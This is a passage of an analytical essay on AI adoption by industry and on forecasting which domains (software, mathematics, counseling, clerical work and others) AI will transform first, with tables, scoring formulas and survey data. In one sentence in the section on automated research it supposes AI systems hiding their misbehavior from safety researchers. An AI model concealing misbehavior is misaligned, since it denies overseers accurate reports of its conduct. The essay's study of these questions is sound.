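The industry that includes software ranks first in AI use, as we would expect if capability determined the order. But health care is slightly above average, despite strict rules and the serious consequences of mistakes. The survey counts any use, so a clinic that drafts appointment letters with AI counts as much as one that uses it for diagnosis. Nursing homes and other residential facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar outpatient services.

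Another measure ranks industries differently. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses using Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, were paying for AI by September 2026. Information was first again, with finance close behind, but health care came below manufacturing and retail. Ramp's customers don't represent all US businesses. The data also leave out free tools and AI built into other software, and many clinics may use AI in those forms.

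*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses in the United Kingdom. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. Real estate ranked second among industries, at 45%, although the GDPx benchmark had left it out. An estate agent can ask a chatbot to describe a flat, then correct the description and publish the listing that afternoon, without a new system, trial or license.

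Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, as the theory of fixed costs predicts. By October 2026, 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. But fixed costs do not explain why the smallest firms were slightly ahead of those with 5 to 19 employees. One possible reason is that a consultant who works alone can start using a chatbot without asking anyone.

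*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census study of the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of the businesses using AI had it in three or fewer functions. The most common was sales and marketing, where 52% of them used it. That work favors AI because mistakes usually do little harm and there is a lot of it to do, since nearly every business has something to sell.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. 69% of firms used AI, far more than in the Census survey, which gives small and large businesses equal weight. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

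Much of this research predates the strongest agents, so it probably understates how much firms rely on AI now. AI use among the largest US firms rose from about 30% to more than 40% between February and October 2026. But firms can start using AI much faster than they can reorganize around it, which is largely what Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

Their view seems strongest for work that needs physical evidence or someone else's permission, and weakest for work that a firm can hand to AI without outside approval. Software is mostly in the second group, and agents took over much of its coding within about two years. Payroll could be next, since a firm can run an AI alongside its existing system for a few months and compare every payslip before switching.

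## How can a ranking of domains be made and tested?

A testable forecast needs an outcome, a threshold, a date and a source for checking the result, and it has to be about either capability or deployed use. A forecast like "payroll could be next" can't be scored, because it gives no date and doesn't define what would count as a change.

Predictions are often loosely worded, even when the people who make them also grade them. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, graded ten of its predictions from 2025 and recorded two hits, three misses and five "partials". A partial often means that the wording left it unclear what would count as a hit.

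### Forecasts for eight domains

The table below lists one proposed capability forecast and one proposed use forecast for each of eight domains. I chose thresholds that would be hard but possible to meet, and they are not predictions.

Two tests of a ranking can start from existing figures. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, workers would have accepted 49.8% of AI output on legal tasks without edits, the lowest share of any job family. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support, according to The Next Web (2026).

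| Domain | Capability by the end of 2028 | What settles it | Use by the end of 2028 | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Maintainers would accept 90% of agents' changes that pass the tests | Repeat of METR's maintainer review | Agents write half of the accepted changes in 1,000 popular open-source projects | Public project records |
| Mathematics | AI solves 50 of 100 open problems that mathematicians pick in January 2027 | Proof-checking software | A third of new papers credit AI with part of a proof | Random sample of 500 papers |
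| Clerical processing | AI runs payroll for 100 firms with errors in under 1 in 1,000 payslips | Comparison with audited payrolls | 25% of businesses use AI for payroll or accounting | Census Bureau survey |
| Customer support | AI resolves 90% of 5,000 real cases, and those customers don't come back within 30 days | Outside audit | AI alone handles half of all contacts at 20 large companies | The same audit |
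| Legal drafting | Lawyers accept 80% of drafts without edits | Repeat of the survey by Mertens and colleagues | Half of lawyers use AI for drafting every week | Random-sample survey |
| Tutoring | Students gain as much on an exam as with a human tutor | Randomized trial | 30% of teenagers use an AI tutor every week | National survey |
| Counseling | After six months, clients' depression scores are within one point of those of a human counselor's clients | Randomized trial | 20% of adults use chatbots for emotional support | Pew Research Center survey |
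| Laboratory biology | 80 of 100 AI-designed experiments work at the first attempt | Independent laboratory | 20% of laboratories let AI choose experiments every month | Random-sample survey |

The capability deadline should apply to the date a model is released, not the date its test results are published. A proof checker can return a result the same day, but a counseling trial with a six-month follow-up might take two years from recruitment to publication. If results had to be published by the end of 2028, counseling would seem to advance more slowly than mathematics partly because it takes longer to test.

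Sources also disappear or change their methods. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, allows for this in its question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* The answer will come from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or, if necessary, a similar study chosen by an expert panel. If nobody pays for the counseling trial, the forecast should be void rather than scored as a "no", because the lack of a trial isn't evidence of failure.

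The order in which domains cross these thresholds depends partly on where I set them, because they aren't equally hard to reach. Comparing how fast domains improve would require testing models from two dates on the same tasks within each domain, then ranking the domains by how much the log-odds of success rose.

### One set of scores, two orders

We can rank the domains by giving each one three scores out of 10, for how easily its work can be checked (*C*), how much it benefits from general progress in AI (*G*), and how easy adoption is (*A*). The scores are my rough guesses, for illustration, and anyone who disagrees can put in others.

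The predicted speed of capability gains is

$$\text{speed} = t \times G + (1 - t) \times C$$

where *t* is the weight on general progress. It is 0.8 if skills transfer well between domains and 0.2 if they transfer poorly. This is a cruder version of the two-term model of coding and counseling. For deployed use, I average the speed with *A*.

| Domain | *C* | *G* | *A* | Capability rank, strong transfer | Capability rank, weak transfer | Use rank, strong transfer | Use rank, weak transfer |
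| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tutoring | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Legal drafting | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Customer support | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Counseling | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Clerical processing | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Laboratory biology | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

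Clerical processing moves the most in the capability ranking, from seventh if transfer is strong to third if transfer is weak, because a payslip is easy to check but a smarter model doesn't help much with a firm's messy records. Legal drafting drops from fourth to seventh. Laboratory biology ranks above counseling if transfer is weak, since an experiment usually gives a clear answer, even if it takes weeks.

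Both orders put software and mathematics at the top, with software far ahead of counseling. So if software pulls ahead of counseling over the next two years, we will learn almost nothing about transfer. We would learn much more from seeing whether AI improves faster at clerical work or at legal drafting.

Small changes in scores can reorder the middle of the table. If transfer is weak, one more point for how easily legal drafts can be checked would move legal drafting from seventh to a tie for fifth.

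The use ranks change less between strong and weak transfer, mainly because half of each use score is the same in both cases. They depend more on what counts as use. I gave counseling a 5 for adoption as a compromise between licensed therapy, which some states don't allow AI to provide, and general chatbots, which anyone can confide in. If I counted general chatbots in full and raised the adoption score to 9, counseling would rise from seventh in use to third with strong transfer and fifth with weak transfer.

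### What forecasters expect for different jobs

The most detailed published forecasts by occupation are on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines and later scores. Forecasters on the Hub predict the percent change in the number of people employed in each occupation in the US, relative to 2025. Metaculus will settle the questions using federal employment statistics, and if the government redefines an occupation, it will convert the new figures back to the 2025 definitions.

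These were Metaculus' combined forecasts on December 5, 2026. By these forecasts, each range has a 50% chance of containing the result.

| Occupation | 2030 | 2035 | Range for 2035 | Forecasters for 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% | 48 |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% | 45 |
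| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% | 53 |
| K-12 teachers | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% | 48 |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 |

Software ranks first, as we would expect if checkable work changes first, but the ranges overlap so much that the order of the top five is very uncertain. The Hub has no question on counselors, clerks, customer support agents or biologists, so it covers only about half of the eight domains.

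The forecasts have also become much milder. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported a first-round forecast that the three hardest-hit occupations would shrink by an average of 17.2% by 2035. The forecast for the same three is now an average decline of 9.6%, even though AI has improved a lot since the first round. Different people may have joined since then, so individual forecasters may not have changed their minds.

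The US government, by contrast, expects the number of developers to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. According to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026), the Bureau rated AI exposure "very high" in 206 of 831 jobs. More than 100 of those 206 jobs pay at least $75,000 and should keep growing. Software developers lead this group, with 174,700 openings.

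Neither forecast is about how much developers use AI. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, found that the number of developers kept rising as each became more productive, because software output grew even faster, by about 9.3% a year. In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, one professional forecaster thinks AI might be "awesome" at software within two years without taking over most developers' jobs. The count of developers can also mislead, because the statistics that settle the Metaculus question leave out the self-employed. A developer who leaves her employer to run a one-person company with ten AI agents would count as a lost job. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* lists a rise in self-employment as a reason to expect a lower figure.

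Expert surveys use vaguer questions, but they include some occupations that the Hub leaves out, such as therapists. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center asked both groups in late 2024 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in particular occupations over 20 years. Among the experts, 73% expected fewer cashiers, 38% fewer lawyers and 31% fewer teachers. According to NBC Miami, 50% expected fewer software engineers. Fewer than half of the experts expected job losses for mental health therapists, as Entrepreneur's *These 3 Professions Are Most Likely to Vanish* reports, and 26% of the public were unsure. These percentages measure how many people expect a fall, not how large a fall they expect, so the survey would show 100% even if every expert expected only 1% fewer cashiers.

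Consultants at McKinsey put clerical work near the front. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers in shrinking occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need new jobs over the next decade. Most of the decline is in office support, retail and transport. But the estimate includes the effects of other automation and broader economic trends as well as AI.

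### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Experts have badly underestimated AI in checkable domains. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a lower quartile of 30% and an upper quartile of 81%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

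The survey closed on September 15, 2025. Less than a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The experts in the survey had allowed 15 years for such a result.

Software forecasts have been no more accurate. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. That meant solving only five of 15 problems, so luck may have helped.

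In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before the survey closed, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Experts may underestimate AI just as much in domains that are harder to check, such as counseling. The errors in these forecasts could show up quickly because the results were quick to check, but nobody has asked experts a question about counseling that a trial could settle.

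Under the broadest forecast of capability, the order of domains would hardly matter. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, AI will do 88% to 97% of the text-based tasks in their survey well enough for the results to be used without edits. They found that newer models had improved by similar amounts in most job families. Community and social service, which includes counseling, was slightly ahead of computing and mathematics, at 61.5% against 55.6%.

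This supports the strong-transfer order, but only for written work that fits on a page or two. Each task came with all the information it needed, and the AI had to answer once, in no more than 700 words. The computing tasks took people 20 hours on average, compared with 11 for community and social service tasks. A treatment plan can look professional without helping the client. The projection also assumes AI keeps improving at its recent pace, which the researchers consider a fast scenario.

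### How much would be due to automated research?

None of these published forecasts isolates the effect of automated AI research on a particular domain. Metaculus comes closest for jobs, because it also asks what total US employment would be if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. The forecast for 2035 is a rise of 0.7% under that condition, compared with a fall of 2.2% without it. But partly different groups of people answered the two questions, and neither question covers why AI improves or which occupations gain.

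In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about automated research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. Progress was measured in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI had first beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median estimate to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%.

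Both groups METR asked thought post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, was the part most likely to speed up. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards belongs to this stage, so if the groups are right, automated research may well benefit checkable work first. METR did not ask them which domains would benefit.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey that compared outcomes under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Global life satisfaction, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, would barely change in either case. The same progress would affect these two outcomes very differently, though life satisfaction depends on much more than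 AI. Rapid progress could also come from larger data centers as easily as from automated researchers.

The same problem will arise when the results come in. Suppose AI improves at coding twice as fast in 2028 as it did in 2025. Automated research might be the reason, but companies may also have bought more computing power, collected millions of coding sessions from customers or paid people to write more practice tasks. Coding has attracted a lot of all three, so AI could have improved faster at coding than at counseling without any automated research.

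Comparing rates of improvement on checkable and judged tasks, before and after research automation rises, would help test a ranking. Suppose the log-odds of success rose by 2.0 a year on checkable tasks and 1.0 on judged tasks before the rise, and by 4.0 and 1.5 after it. If progress had doubled on all tasks, the rate for judged tasks would have reached 2.0. The shortfall suggests that whatever changed favored checkable tasks.

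To make this comparison, researchers need to know when automation rose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how many of them a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to computing power instead of people. Any one metric can mislead on its own. For example, a company might cut its research staff because it is short of money, but if researchers also spent far less time writing code, automation would be a better explanation. If companies published such figures, outsiders could compare companies whose computing power grew at similar rates and check whether the gap widened first at those that automated early.

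Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing how much automation speeds up safety research and capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. The comparison would test within AI companies whether work that is easier to check speeds up more, without waiting for a counseling trial.

A controlled experiment would be more convincing. In April 2026, METR classified contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, by whether they came from people or agents. Someone could train two models with the same data and computing power, one using only the people's improvements and the other also using the agents'. They could then test both models on code and have human experts grade their conversation. They could repeat this with practice tasks that agents had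 built. Any difference between the two models would come from the agents' work, though small models might not behave like large ones.

Forecasters could help by answering each question about a domain twice, once assuming AI does most AI research by 2028 and once assuming it doesn't. Both answers would assume the same computing power. But only one of the two conditions will come true, so half the answers could never be scored.

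### Scoring a predicted order

Once the results are in, a rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the actual one. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *n* is the number of domains and *d* is the difference between a domain's predicted and actual rank. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an exactly reversed one scores −1.

Suppose that by the end of 2028, capability has improved fastest in software, followed by customer support, tutoring, clerical processing and counseling. The table shows how both illustrative capability orders, reduced to these five domains, would score against that result.

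| Domain | Actual rank | Rank with weak transfer | *d*² | Rank with strong transfer | *d*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer support | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tutoring | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clerical processing | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Counseling | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** | | **4** |

The weak-transfer order scores 1 − 36/120, or 0.7, and the strong-transfer order scores 0.8. Five domains can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a random order would score at least 0.7 about 12% of the time and at least 0.8 about 7% of the time. The chance of doing as well by luck falls below 5% only at a score of 0.9 or higher, which allows at most one swap between neighboring domains. With all eight domains, a score of about 0.64 would be enough.

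A rank correlation also doesn't account for how close the results were or how sure the forecaster was. If support and tutoring improve at almost the same speed, putting them in the wrong order lowers the correlation as much as swapping any other two neighbors in the ranking.

Forecasters could instead give a probability for each pair of domains, such as a 95% chance that software improves faster than counseling and a 55% chance that support improves faster than tutoring. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the predicted event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster would score 0.30 for being wrong about support and tutoring, and 0.90 for being wrong about software and counseling.
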